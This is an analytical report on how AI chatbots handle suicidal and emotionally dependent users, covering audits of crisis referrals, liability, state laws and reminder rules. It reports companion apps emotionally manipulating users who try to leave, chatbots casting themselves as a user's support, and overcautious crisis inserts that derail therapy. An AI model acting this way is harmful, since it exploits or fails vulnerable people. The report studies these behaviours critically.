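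Disordered eating is easy to miss because it resembles behavior people admire. Mpathic, a company that AI laboratories pay for advice on conversations with at-risk users, had clinicians test six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but did worse when users presented disordered eating as dieting, discipline or fitness. Some systems may not be designed to detect it. The six crisis categories in Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026), *Between Help and Harm*, include substance abuse and risk-taking but not eating disorders. That study also found that all five models it tested responded poorly to indirect or ambiguous signs of risk.

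Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only if the correct answers are known, and with indirect messages it may not be clear what a correct flag would be. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 10,003 indirect expressions of distress, many of them from Singapore. Six practitioners labelled the same 30 cases for what the person meant, why they might have written it and how to respond. On average, two clinicians agreed on only about 55% of the labels that either of them chose, and two peer supporters on 51%. Krishnan and colleagues found much closer agreement among three psychiatrists, who never differed by more than one level on 20 posts, but those posts were blunter and the psychiatrists judged only severity.

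### What the alarm sets off

When one flag in eight is correct, seven people receive a safeguard they didn't need for each person who needed it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the safeguard affects those seven people.

If the alarm adds a banner above a full answer, seven mistakes do little harm compared with the benefit of reaching one person who is planning suicide, although the forum complaint shows that they do some. If the alarm replaces the answer with a hotline number, seven people lose a conversation they wanted. Some alarms also alert people outside the chat, as OpenAI's notifications to parents do. A mistaken notification can't be taken back, and a mistaken visit from the police can be dangerous, so those measures need a far better detector or a check by a person first.

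Having people check every flag would take thousands of reviewers. On a service with 900 million weekly users, the first detector in the table would produce about 10 million flags a week. If a reviewer took five minutes over each, the company would need more than 21,000 reviewers working full time. With the better detector, it would still need about 4,500. A law that requires a company to halt a conversation until a moderator has read it therefore forces the company to hire on that scale, leave people in crisis waiting, or raise the threshold for flagging and miss more of them.

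An easier check is for the chatbot to ask each flagged user directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. Suppose 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 5% of the others (these rates are also invented). Of the 11,410 people the first detector flagged, 1,140 at risk and about 500 others would say yes, so about seven in ten alarms would now be correct. The 285 people at risk who said no would still have been asked, and would have received any help offered with the question.

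The check works only while people answer honestly. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If users learn that answering "yes" brings the police, more of those in danger will say no, and the company's own response will have made the detector less accurate. A company therefore needs different thresholds for different responses. It can use a low one for asking a question or showing a crisis line number, but it needs a much higher one for any response that users would lie to avoid.

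## Choosing what the chatbot says to a suicidal user

Once a detector flags a user, the chatbot's reply may be the only one the person gets from anyone that night. Companies, clinicians and legislators disagree about what it should contain.

### Four kinds of reply

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot that he doesn't think he wants to be alive any more. The chatbot can refuse, saying that it can't talk about this. It can give him the number for the 988 crisis line and not engage with anything else he writes, or it can give him the number and continue the conversation. It can also first ask what has happened and whether he is thinking of killing himself, then raise outside help once it knows more.

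People who distrust language models like the idea of a chatbot that refuses to talk with a suicidal user, or refers him elsewhere and stops, because a chatbot that writes very little can't write much that harms him. If the conversation continues for another forty messages, the chatbot could write something harmful, such as agreeing with him that nothing will get better. But he came to talk, and if the chatbot stops, he may have nobody to talk to.

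A review cited by Judd, Vaz and colleagues in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* found that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. This counters a long-standing worry that asking might put the idea into someone's head. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly did consistently better than those that avoided it. Both findings come from research on clinical care, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

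The best reply probably depends on how urgent the danger is. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside wants a chatbot to first work out whether someone is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. If the person is in acute crisis, she wants it to focus on the next ten minutes, connect them to 988 and offer ways to calm down while they are on the line. She also wants it to always refuse requests for a suicide method. A chatbot can refuse and still keep talking to the person.

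### What a crisis line can do

A referral is useful only if people call crisis lines and the calls help. The evidence that the calls help is encouraging but not conclusive. In 2007 the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould and colleagues published an evaluation of eight American crisis centres, covering 1,085 suicidal callers. The callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness kept falling over the following weeks. But the researchers reached only about a third of them again, and had no comparison group of suicidal people who hadn't called. People who call when they feel worst may well feel somewhat better an hour later even without the call.

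The evidence that people call the crisis line number they are given is weaker. According to research that Nepal and colleagues cite, only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide call. Many patients who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend the follow-up appointment. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes to seeking it but, on average, have not changed behaviour. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

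It isn't surprising when a suicidal user turns down a crisis line number. Including the number still takes almost no effort, and the user may call it later. But if most users don't call, the rest of the reply matters more to most of them than the number does.

### How people experience a refusal

In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 Americans about what it is like to receive these replies. Of these, 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 were therapists, psychiatrists, peer support workers or other professionals. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Based on the interviews, they divided a refusal into five stages: what the user expects beforehand, what triggers the refusal, how the chatbot words it, where the chatbot refers the user, and what happens afterwards.

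Each of these can go wrong. One user thought of ChatGPT as a friend and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something, because a friend would have. Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He found this infantilising because he already knew he could call one. A disabled woman was wary of 988 because a call might bring the police to her door. One professional pointed out that a therapist who has had to break a client's trust can try to repair it later, which a chatbot may be unable to do.

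Gentler wording doesn't necessarily help. Users distinguished a "hard" refusal, in which the chatbot says plainly that it can't help, from a "soft" one, in which it steers them to another topic. The disabled woman said the hard kind had made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer it because she could at least tell what was happening, whereas the soft kind was camouflaged. A company that replaces an abrupt refusal with a tactful change of subject may therefore please new users but annoy experienced ones.

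Some people were later glad of the referral. The man who had been angry with ChatGPT said it had been right to tell him to seek help and that he wished he had listened sooner, though he also mentioned living ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The professionals mostly supported referral too, but one said it could feel as if the AI were hanging up. Another thought deferring to human help was the only defensible default, because nobody can know how a user will interpret anything else.

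In the survey, participants rated the psychological impact of sample refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, both close to the midpoint of 4. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, people expected refusals to be more harmful in the first few hours (3.49) than in the long run (4.07).

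Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support. The samples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post complaints. The study therefore provides a good list of the ways a refusal can hurt users, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Crisis advice in the middle of therapy

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who interrupts with reassurance undermines the exercise. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 250 moments from synthetic sessions of this therapy and had three others score the replies from 0 to 1.

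The four models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, with average scores between 0.91 and 1. But in the highest-risk scenarios, three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 on therapeutic appropriateness. The most common fault was grounding, the same technique that OpenAI's policy offers to distressed users, which in these scenarios pulls the patient out of the memory. The judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis lines or emergency services where they did not belong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 2. In one scenario, Gemini responded to a patient recalling a hostage-taking with advice to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

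These numbers are not very reliable. Only six of the 250 scenarios were in the highest risk group, and the paper gives Sonnet's score for them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. The judges also disagreed widely about what was appropriate, with one giving an average of 0.52 and another 0.90 for the same replies. Suhas and colleagues did not compare any model with a version without safety training, so their explanation of the faults is an inference.

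A second experiment makes that explanation harder to accept. The same models did exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy, 146 ordinary and 29 with added language such as a mention of self-harm. Qwen and Gemini, which had done badly in the exposure scenarios, were almost unaffected by the added language. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, left nearly 30% of the altered exercises incomplete. Sonnet typically did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety, and at least one judge flagged such a safety addition in 31% of the altered exercises. The paper counts this as interference. But a human therapist would presumably also ask about safety if a client had just mentioned self-harm, and might be negligent not to.

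A sympathetic reply with a hotline number can still be the wrong reply, though some models mostly avoid this mistake. Few people do exposure therapy with a chatbot, but many describe terrible things that happened to them years ago. Someone who is finally describing an assault needs a reply that treats the assault as over.

### An older model that withdrew

Judd and colleagues tested whether a model would keep a suicidal person talking. In July 2025 they had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model about as capable as GPT-4o mini. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a previous attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital, with one in each message. After every reply, the participant marked which of five elements of good practice it contained.

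Almost all of the model's 829 replies expressed empathy and told the client to seek some kind of help. The model named a specific service in 41% of replies but invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14%. As the client disclosed more, the model acknowledged the risk more often but invited further discussion less often. When the seventh message disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of what it would have been at the start of the conversation.

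A person who has just disclosed seven reasons for concern might well notice the chatbot withdrawing from the conversation. Judd and colleagues argue that this can feel like stigma and discourage people from seeking help elsewhere. However, they tested only one model, on five sequences of disclosures. That model was already modest by 2025 standards, and more recent models fail in different ways.

### What current chatbots do when the user says no

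The audit by Nepal and colleagues, which found a referral in 99.7% of first replies, also tested how chatbots respond when the user declines one. The simulated user opened with one of 15 statements, five at each of three levels of disclosure, from passive ideation to intent. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, at first with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" and later by writing that nobody would understand. Once a reply contained no referral or the user had declined ten times, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history. Each of the 17 chatbots had 150 of these conversations, for a total of 2,550 conversations and 41,450 replies.

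The first replies were uniform and good. Nearly all named a specific service, and 72.6% also asked about the user's safety. Later replies varied widely between chatbots. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence, the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. The average ran from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94, out of a possible 10, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots, in at least half of their conversations, stopped recommending help the first time the user declined. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the user had declined ten times.

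The table gives percentages for six of the chatbots. Its three middle columns cover the replies between the user's first "no" and the change of subject.

| Chatbot | Conversations still referring after ten declines | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about safety | Replies offering to go on talking | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
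| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 82.6 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0 | 43.1 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 19.2 | 83.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came close to referring the user and stopping there. It worded every reply differently, so it was not pasting in a fixed message, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. Of the other chatbots, all but the three most persistent offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies, whereas OLMo had rarely invited its clients to say more.

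The choice of chatbot made more difference than what the user had disclosed. Users who expressed intent got 1.26 more rounds of referral than those with passive ideation. Severity mattered more after the user changed the subject, when 68.4% of conversations that began with intent contained a new referral, compared with 40% of those that began with passive ideation. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the user had moved on to writing about castles.

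Five of the chatbots were newer versions of others in the study, and all five persisted less than their predecessors. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines and from 9.94 to 9.33 in the Gemini line. The two Claude lines were already near zero. The versions in each pair came out within about three months of each other, so this consistent drop over one summer doesn't yet establish a long-term trend.

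The audit has two large limitations. The user was a script with no age or history that declined in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote, while a real person might soften, explain or leave. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models through a developer interface, without the system prompt (hidden instructions) or extra safety layers that a consumer app may add. The results describe the models' default behavior, and someone using the ChatGPT or Gemini app could get different replies.

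### Respecting a "no", or dropping a duty

Low persistence can be read as respect. An adult who has seen a crisis line number and said no learns nothing new from seeing it again. Mill would let a bystander warn the man on the bridge, but a bystander who repeats the warning ten times is no longer informing him. He may also drive the man away, and then nobody is talking to him. On this reading, Claude Opus 5.5 did rather well. It stopped pressing at once, always asked about the user's safety as it did so, and returned to outside help after the change of subject in three-quarters of its conversations.

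The other reading is that the chatbot gave up too easily. "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" is a mild refusal, and few friends would accept it from someone who had just said that today was their last day. A soft paternalist would add that a decision made in that state may not be fully voluntary. Asking whether the user is safe is only a partial substitute for suggesting outside help, because if he says no, the chatbot has little else to offer.

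Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is worrying. In one conversation, when the user said no to crisis lines, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", though it asked about safety in the same message. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that people tend to return to whomever they last confided in, so replies like this could make the next referral harder to accept. The link between dropping referrals sooner and offering support is somewhat uncertain, because it depends on how a language model classified the replies. Three other models that classified a sample of them found fewer in which the chatbot presented itself as the user's support.

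The audit's measure of persistence makes it hard to choose between the readings. It stopped counting at the first reply without a referral, and the user then changed the subject. A chatbot that would have listened for two or three messages before raising the crisis line again, as a good counsellor might, therefore scored zero, the same as one that would never have mentioned it again.

Dropping the referral after one polite "no" seems respectful when a user has passive ideation, because many people who wish they were dead are in no immediate danger and want a conversation. It is much harder to defend when a user has stated an intent to die by suicide, unless the chatbot soon returns to the referral. A sensible chatbot would persist much more with the second group, but on average these chatbots persisted only slightly more.

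### Asking what stands in the way

Suicide prevention programmes train "gatekeepers", who are teachers, clergy, peers and others likely to meet a suicidal person before any clinician does. In one programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, the gatekeeper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and connects them to it. Persuading someone who declines help depends heavily on finding out what puts them off and trying to solve that problem.

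Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping them. GLM 5.3, the chatbot that asked most often, did so in 12.2% of its replies after the user first declined. The count leaves out replies that guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for example by mentioning that the helpline was free and confidential. But guessing is a poor substitute for asking because people's reasons differ so much. Someone who fears that a call will bring the police needs different help from someone who can't bear to speak aloud, or someone who called last year and spent forty minutes on hold.

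In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) want developers to build chatbots that ask a suicidal user about risk and then stay engaged during the referral. The chatbot would work with the user to find a realistic next step, such as joining a local peer group or getting help with housing. It could rehearse a crisis line call with them or help them write a safety plan, a short list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. It would be open about its limits and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. The proposal is for adults and older adolescents.

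A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study suggested the simpler approach of asking the user which they would be more likely to use, 988 or a text line. Choosing between two services gives the user some control and may be easier than deciding whether to seek help at all.

A human gatekeeper has advantages that a chatbot lacks. A teacher can walk a pupil to the counsellor's office and ask the next day how it went. A companion chatbot may have spent months playing a zany alien, to use Kaveladze and colleagues' example, and a sudden risk assessment from that character would be jarring. Persuasion can also become manipulation. Another clinician in Tang and colleagues' study proposed that a chatbot use the user's reluctance to disappoint it to get them to call. That might work, but it relies on the same attachment that can make other people's help seem unnecessary.

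It seems easy to make a model follow such methods in a single reply. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a system prompt based on Question, Persuade, Refer and similar techniques, and tested it on 500 dangerous requests, a fifth of them about suicide and self-harm. The prompt raised the model's score for the quality of its refusals by 28.1% and its score for referring people to outside help by 46.8%. When they instead trained the model on examples built from 14 handwritten replies, it refused and referred almost perfectly, but its replies were less relevant to what the user had written. A company that trains a model to make referrals may therefore make its conversations worse. Because a system prompt can change replies this much, consumer apps may not behave like the bare models in Nepal and colleagues' audit.

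We don't know whether a chatbot trained as a gatekeeper would get more people to seek help. Nepal and colleagues say that the best way to continue after a user declines is untested. The case for asking about obstacles is that it follows established practice with humans, takes only one sentence, and treats the user as someone with reasons for declining.

### Whether liability makes replies blunt

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh blame the law for bad replies. They argue that no company can prevent every suicide among its users. If a company is liable for any conversation later linked to a death, it will protect itself by showing the 988 crisis line whether or not the user mentioned suicide, or by ending the conversation. Such replies can shame people and stop them from saying more. The threat of lawsuits also discourages companies from investing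 in better ways to detect and answer suicidal thoughts.

Talking with a suicidal man for three hours probably exposes a chatbot's maker to more legal risk than giving him a crisis line number and stopping. The long conversation leaves hundreds of messages, and a lawyer needs only one terrible one. The short reply leaves almost nothing to quote, even if the man felt abandoned and told nobody else.

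One argument for liability is that a company that pays nothing when its product contributes to a death has less reason to spend money on preventing another. Frances, a psychiatrist, accuses OpenAI of having put engagement before safety, since a safer chatbot would be less agreeable and less profitable. He does not trust the company, but thinks lawsuits, bad publicity and campaigning can make it change. OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to a more cautious model a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, which gives his view some support. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose documents that outsiders would otherwise never see. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so an overcautious response could in principle be negligent too, for example if evidence showed that ending conversations abruptly put people in danger.

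Neither theory fits the current models very well. Miers and Yeh would predict that every first reply includes a crisis line number, and Nepal and colleagues found that nearly all did, even for passive ideation. But models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers, who presumably worry less about American juries, gave the number about as reliably as OpenAI's. Several states also require companion chatbots to make this referral, and protecting companies from lawsuits would not remove that duty. Miers and Yeh would also predict that chatbots cut people off, but most offered to keep talking. OpenAI's models also urged users less strongly to seek outside help in the months after Florida sued the company.

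Supporters of liability have to explain why companies facing much the same courts built chatbots at opposite ends of the scale. The most persistent one hardly ever asked about safety. The least persistent often presented themselves as the user's support, which is uncomfortably close to the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. Courts may have decided too few of these cases for companies to know what would protect them. Or the lawsuits may affect the consumer apps more than the underlying models, an effect the audit couldn't detect.

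Miers and Yeh suggest considering a shield like Section 230, the American law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports this suggestion with the law's history. A court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for users' posts because it moderated them, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress passed Section 230 to remove that disincentive. The analogy is imperfect because Section 230 covers what other people write, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. A broad shield could also protect a company whose chatbot encouraged a user's suicide.

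Kaveladze and colleagues propose a narrower version, a safe harbour for developers who can show that their product follows design guidelines for crisis support. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention, so some of their employers stand to gain. It is still the better idea, because it addresses the fear that every attempt to help will end in court, yet gives no protection to companies that make no attempt. The safe harbour resembles Utah's defence for therapy chatbots and would share its weakness if nobody checked whether companies followed the guidelines.

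### What Oregon requires after the first referral

Oregon's companion chatbot law, which takes effect in 2027, covers users who keep talking about suicide after a referral. It first requires the chatbot to give anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts or intent the contact details for 988 and a link. An earlier draft, *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would then have required the chatbot to repeat the referral for as long as the user kept expressing such thoughts or intent, which is close to what Gemini 3.7 Flash does.

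The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* records that the legislature later changed what the protocol had to contain. The enacted law leaves the next step to clinical best practices, and according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, operators must publish how those practices inform what they do when a user continues after a referral. An operator therefore has to do something further, but can choose what. This is better than the draft because it lets the chatbot ask about obstacles. But clinicians have no settled practice for a chatbot whose user has declined help, so the first operators will partly invent the standard that courts later apply to them.

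Operators must also publish the number of referrals they make each year. A high number could mean that a chatbot is good at noticing people in danger, that it flags everybody, or that it repeats its referrals. The number of users who first declined help but later agreed to try it would be more useful, and a chatbot could collect it by asking them.

Colorado's and Georgia's laws also require a crisis protocol. Georgia's makes operators give users who express suicidal thoughts access to crisis resources, according to the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026). Only injured users can enforce Oregon's law, by suing for their actual losses or $1,000 in statutory damages, and the attorney general has no role. By contrast, Georgia's law rules out private lawsuits over violations, as Riggall (2026) reports in *Ga. Law Expands Safeguards For Chatbot Users*.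 Comparing how chatbots answer suicidal users in the two states could test Miers and Yeh's argument, though a company that fears lawsuits in Oregon will probably change its replies in Georgia as well.

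## Reminders, time limits and rules against manipulation

Crisis protocols affect only users who write something alarming. Several state laws also regulate ordinary conversations, to keep people from becoming too dependent on a chatbot. Some of these rules require companies to inform or restrict users, and others limit what companies may build.

### The notices and the theory behind them

The most common rule requires chatbots to repeat a notice that they aren't human. According to MultiState, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests that some companies may show the hourly notice to everyone, because running two schedules is hard without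 knowing who is a minor.

Every three hours, operators in California must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's new law repeals that rule. The repeal takes effect in January 2027, but the replacement, a periodic notice in language suited to children, does not apply to operators until July. For those six months, California will apparently require no regular reminder for minors.

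Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that people know a chatbot is an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. This is a subtler justification for these notices than the obvious one, that users forget they are talking to a machine.

### The argument that reminders can backfire

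Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute this in an opinion article published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. As summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots learn nothing new from a notice, because studies show that they already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway.

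They also argue that some people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine, which won't judge them or turn their schoolmates against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener. Reminding them that no human is listening could therefore lead them to confide more and become more attached.

Finally, the researchers argue that a reminder can hurt. Some users get comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person, and someone who feels supported by nothing else may feel even more alone after reading the notice. In the most extreme cases, they warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. This last claim is the most speculative. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo draws on reports about a few teenagers who died, and acknowledges that outside stress and mental health problems may explain the pattern she describes.

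There is good evidence that users know they are talking to an AI. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that users were generally not confused about what chatbots are, drawing on more than a year of interviews with chatbot users, clinicians and developers by Data & Society, a research institute. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, one participant described being sad about confiding in an AI because they had nobody else to talk to. But the participant seems to have felt this way without being reminded that the chatbot was an AI, so the remark doesn't show that a reminder would make things worse.

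If users already know they are talking to a chatbot, a reminder can affect them only by bringing that fact back to mind. Bores assumes this too, but he expects the user to then step back, while his critics fear that the user will feel lonelier or confide more.

### What experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to see or not see the notices these laws require. The nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. *CompanionSim* (2026), an analysis of synthetic conversations, found that a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI were associated with slightly lower ratings for likability, humanlikeness and emotional trust. That gives Bores some support, but a study of simulated users can't show whether disclaimers make people lonelier.

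The notices may also stop working if people see them too often. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude, cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them. It recommends showing fewer redundant warnings and giving users some control over how often they appear. Participants saw the paper's own warnings for only about a week, which is too short to tell whether they would keep paying attention.

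Another reason to expect little from a one-sentence label every three hours is that people respond to how a chatbot behaves throughout a conversation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), users judging how human a chatbot seemed mostly attended to cues such as the flow of the conversation, the speed of its replies and its ability to take their perspective.

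### What a notice is still good for

A notice at the start of a conversation that the chatbot is not human takes a few seconds to read, leaves the user's options intact and makes deception harder. Washington also requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Someone who believes they are talking to a person can't make an informed choice about what to disclose, so even a strict anti-paternalist should accept these rules.

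The notice may also help a minority of users who are confused. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and delusional thinking, argues that people whose conditions impair their ability to test beliefs against reality may face a higher risk of harmful changes in belief. But according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is a conscious being trapped in a server could accept that statement and still hold the belief.

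These are good reasons for the first notice but much weaker ones for the sixth. The three-hour rule also repeats the notice to the wrong people. Someone who chats for twenty minutes a day never sees a repeat, while someone who talks all evening does, and the heaviest users in the ChatGPT trial described earlier were also the loneliest. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about who gets hurt, the repeated notices will tend to reach those people.

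Timing the notice by context could avoid this, but the proposals conflict. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when to send reminders and when to pause them, and suspects that reminders do less harm in less emotional conversations. Oduro wants disclosures during "emotionally heavy exchanges". Her disclosures would cover the chatbot's limitations and the signs of dependence, as well as the fact that it is an AI. But a woman describing her divorce may not want to read about signs of dependence just then.

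A reasonable compromise would be to give the notice at the start, repeat it whenever a user seems to believe that the chatbot is a person, and postpone scheduled repeats while a user is in distress. New York's section makes no exception for distress. If a user discloses suicidal thoughts two hours and fifty-five minutes into a conversation, the operator must still tell them five minutes later that they are not talking to a human. Letting operators delay the notice until the user is calmer would have almost no downside.

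### Limits on time

California's Adam's Law goes beyond reminders by limiting children, by default, to one hour per session and two hours a day. These limits respond to what the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026) calls "the risk of prolonged chatbot interactions". Under the text in GovBuddy, the limits cannot be changed if no parent has linked an account. A teenager therefore has no way to get more time if her parents are uninterested or if they are the subject she wants to discuss.

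The daily limit counts time on all of one operator's companion chatbots, but not on those of its competitors. The law also doesn't define how long a pause must last before a new session starts. A more serious problem is that the time limits have no safety exception, although the law's restriction on memory has one. If a girl starts to disclose suicidal thoughts in the fifty-ninth minute, the operator must refer her to a crisis service, but the conversation is still supposed to end a minute later. A sensible operator would let her continue, and the law should explicitly allow this.

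*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides the best evidence that using AI less can help people. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with other people. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result therefore suggests that even practical use replaces some human contact, perhaps because people ask ChatGPT things they would otherwise ask a colleague. It is weak evidence about a teenager who confides in a chatbot because there is nobody else. Stopping altogether for two weeks is also quite different from limiting use to two hours a day.

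Another argument for limiting sessions is that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI has admitted. But a company could deal with that by starting a fresh conversation after an hour, without locking the user out, which counts against a hard session limit under the proportionality test. A two-hour daily limit for children needs a separate justification, that chatting for longer is bad for them, and nobody has shown that two hours is the right number.

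Prompts to take a break are gentler, but there is even less evidence about them. Sarker, Dey and Mukta (2025), in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use*, surveyed 109 people and found that 19.3% would not use an app that limited their phone use, because they disliked the restriction or found such apps annoying. The researchers then tested notifications on undergraduates for three weeks and reported a proof of concept. This is weak evidence for a rule about chatbots, although a prompt that users can dismiss does little harm if it fails.

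### When the user tries to leave

Some companion chatbots encourage users to keep talking when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, exchanging four pairs of messages before saying it was leaving. Two researchers then classified the apps' replies.

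Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or pleading with them to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies in 200 attempts, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users into staying.

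To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, or a neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The table gives averages. It shows the effect on time as Cohen's d, which is the difference from the kind goodbye divided by how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

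| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Effect on time (d) | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | – | 45.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 1.02 | 43.0 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 73.8 |
| Demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 0.60 | 60.2 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 47.9 |
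| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 70.0 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after the farewell and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

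These harms are small in themselves. The most effective tactic kept people in the conversation less than a minute and a half longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Participants had also talked with Jessie for at most fifteen minutes. It is unknown whether a plea to stay is more effective after six months, or whether it keeps a 14-year-old awake until 3 a.m.

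The last column of the table provides the best argument for regulation. People said they would leave an app that pleaded or threatened, so competition may discourage those tactics. But the hint held people longest and made them no more likely to quit than a neutral goodbye did, so a company has no commercial reason to give it up.

### Restricting the company or the user

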